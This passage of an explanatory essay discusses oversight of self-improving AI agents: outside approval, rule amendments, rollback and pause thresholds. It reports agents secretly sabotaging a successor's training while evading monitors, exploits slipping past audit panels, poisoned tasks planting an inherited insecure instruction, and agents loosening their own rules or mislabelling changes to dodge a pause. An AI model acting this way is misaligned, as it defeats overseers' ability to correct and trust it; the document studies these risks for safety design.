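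It also matters who the owner is. Yang writes about agents that serve one person, and that person can reasonably set the agents' goals. But a factory's owner may gain from weaker pollution rules while the neighbours breathe dirtier air.

### Approval from outside the system

Pu and colleagues discuss a more general arrangement, in which an improving system may propose a new safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it. They recommend keeping three powers outside what the system can modify: final approval of changes, control of permissions, and recovery when something goes wrong.

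L3M, one of the systems reviewed, runs on software whose permission properties the proof assistant Lean has checked. It also requires someone other than the optimising agent to control the specifications and evaluation criteria. L3M has no theorem that a whole working session is safe, so this separation of powers protects against only one kind of failure.

When people approve a new evaluator, they also need to know what it changes. Pu and colleagues recommend running the old and new evaluators on the same saved versions and comparing both with a protected reference. Suppose the old evaluator accepts 60 of 100 saved programs. The new one accepts 15 that the old one rejected and rejects 5 that the old one accepted, so it accepts 70 in total. Reviewers can concentrate on the 20 disputed programs, but they should also sample the others in case both evaluators make the same mistake.

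Outside approval is weaker if the agents supply the evidence. Research agents may control the experiments, the scores and the report that a reviewer reads. Pu and colleagues cite an audit in which some exploits got past a second panel with entirely different members. In another test, RSI Control Arena, agents secretly sabotaged the training of a successor while still performing well on their assigned task. Monitors caught more of the sabotage when they could read the agents' reasoning, but still missed some.

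Requiring many approvals is not enough either. Suppose three bodies share authority over the specification, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of approving a harmful amendment and a 5 percent chance of blocking a necessary one.

| Signatures required | Chance that a harmful amendment passes | Chance that a necessary amendment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
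| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring every signature protects against drift but makes lock-in much more likely. Requiring two of three is a good compromise in this example, but only because the bodies make their mistakes independently. If all three rely on the same report from the agents, they may well make the same mistake.

### Tightening, loosening and undoing

Defining a specification as a set of acceptable runs suggests a rule about who may change what. An amendment that removes runs from the set tightens the specification, while one that only adds runs loosens it. Every program that met the old version also meets the loosened one.

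Loosening the specification is therefore technically easy. The agents need no new proofs and nothing stops working, so the danger is easy to miss. Tightening takes more work. A ban on CFCs, for example, might require the agents to prove again that 10,000 existing programs are safe and replace those that fail. An ecosystem could let agents adopt tighter rules if they prove that the new rules allow nothing the old ones prohibited, and let only people loosen the rules. This would resemble how Yang treats reduced and expanded authority differently.

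Even tightening a rule can do harm. A rule that lets nobody into the control room is stricter than one that admits only authorised staff, but it locks out the people who might need to intervene. Agents that tighten their own rules should also have to prove that the red button, the control room and the amendment procedure still work as before.

People can also weaken a specification gradually, even with proper approval for each change. If the owners raise the emissions limit by 5 percent every year, each increase may look small, but after twenty years the limit is 2.65 times the original. Reviewers should compare every amendment with the founding version as well as the latest one. Some measures of drift compare an agent's answers in the same way.

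Restoring the specification's old text may not undo the effects of an amendment. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, the system that can change its own procedure for making changes. Poisoned test tasks led it to store an instruction to skip checking whether a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks. The instruction survived further rounds on clean tasks, but disappeared in a run that explicitly penalised the vulnerability.

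After a bad amendment, people would have to find every program the factory had accepted under it, along with the skills, stored data and new factories derived from those programs. They would then have to test whether the fault was gone and whether the factory could still do its normal work. These repairs would not undo harm already done outside the factory, such as a solvent released into the river.

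The designs differ in who has authority and in what people can undo.

| Design | Who can change the rules | What stays fixed | How people reverse a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchangeable specification | Nobody | The whole specification | No changes to reverse, and no way to correct mistakes |
| Specification the agents can edit | The agents | Nothing | Only if the agents cooperate |
| Russell's uncertain agent | People, through their behaviour | The aim of satisfying human preferences and the method of learning them | New evidence, which the agent weighs against the old |
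| Yang's layers | The owner, or the agent for limited subgoals | The safety constitution and the controls outside the agent | Restore the last version known to work |
| Outside approval, as in Pu and colleagues | Authorised people outside the system | Their power to approve changes and to recover | Restore an earlier version, clean up what later versions inherited, and test again |

Outside approval with a small core of fixed prohibitions seems the best of these options for a factory. It lets people correct the mistake about CFCs, and the agents can't grant themselves permission to make new ones. Its weakness is that it relies on those people staying independent and well informed.

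### When to stop

If every change has to pass a checker, people can pause self-improvement by telling the checker to reject all new versions, while the current programs keep running. The pause also blocks repairs, so people may want an exception for urgent security fixes. Agents would then have a reason to label ordinary improvements as urgent fixes, and somebody outside the system would have to decide which fixes were really urgent.

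Deciding when to pause is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* starts from the view that recursive self-improvement will probably come from many improvements that build on one another, in models, tools and the systems that coordinate agents, rather than from a single breakthrough. It reports no consensus yet on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The initiative aims to identify usable thresholds with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies.

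Part of the difficulty is telling ordinary progress from dangerous progress. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks where routine AI development ends and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A coding agent that fixes a bug in a training program is arguably part of a recursive loop, but hardly anyone would pause development over it. The factory could draw a clearer line by treating changes to its scheduler as routine and requiring human approval for changes to the agents that write or approve code.

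A threshold for pausing can be based on capability, such as completing a month of research without help, or on risk, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a fatal leak. Risk is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to measure, so a pause will probably depend on capability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) on AI research automation covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public track it. It warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. It also points out that each generation of AI shapes the next more as AI does more of the research.

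The effect on a stopping rule is easy to calculate. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every D months, and people need T months to test a system, interpret the results and act on them. By the time they act, capability has grown by a factor of

2^(T/D).

If the danger begins at 100 and T is three months, they have to respond to the following measurements:

| Capability doubles every | Growth before people act | Measurement that should trigger a pause |
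|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 84 |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 71 |
| 3 months | 2 times | 50 |
| 1 month | 8 times | 12.5 |

With monthly doubling, people would have to stop while the system still seemed far from the danger, and they would face strong pressure to continue. Real capabilities also don't rise along one smooth scale. A safer rule is to forbid the next version until people have finished evaluating the current one. This keeps capability from getting ahead of evaluation, but it also limits improvement to the evaluators' pace, and a competitor without such a rule might overtake the factory.

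People can't review every change. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and a reviewer can read 20, the factory needs 50 reviewers. If the number of changes doubles every six months, it needs about 51,000 after five years. With a pre-set specification, a checker can handle the changes to programs, and people can concentrate on changes to the rules. If there were ten amendments a year, people would have weeks to review each one, however fast the software improved.

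AI companies don't have this division of labour, because no specification covers the models they build. According to Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, while people direct the experiments. Those people can still stop the work, but they increasingly rely on AI systems to tell them whether they should.

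Outsiders have even less evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the kind of evidence a threshold would require, but it came out about two weeks before the company's planned stock market listing, and Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors. The stated reason for Anthropic's redactions was that the evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques. That may be a good reason, but a regulator deciding on a pause would need to see what Anthropic removed.
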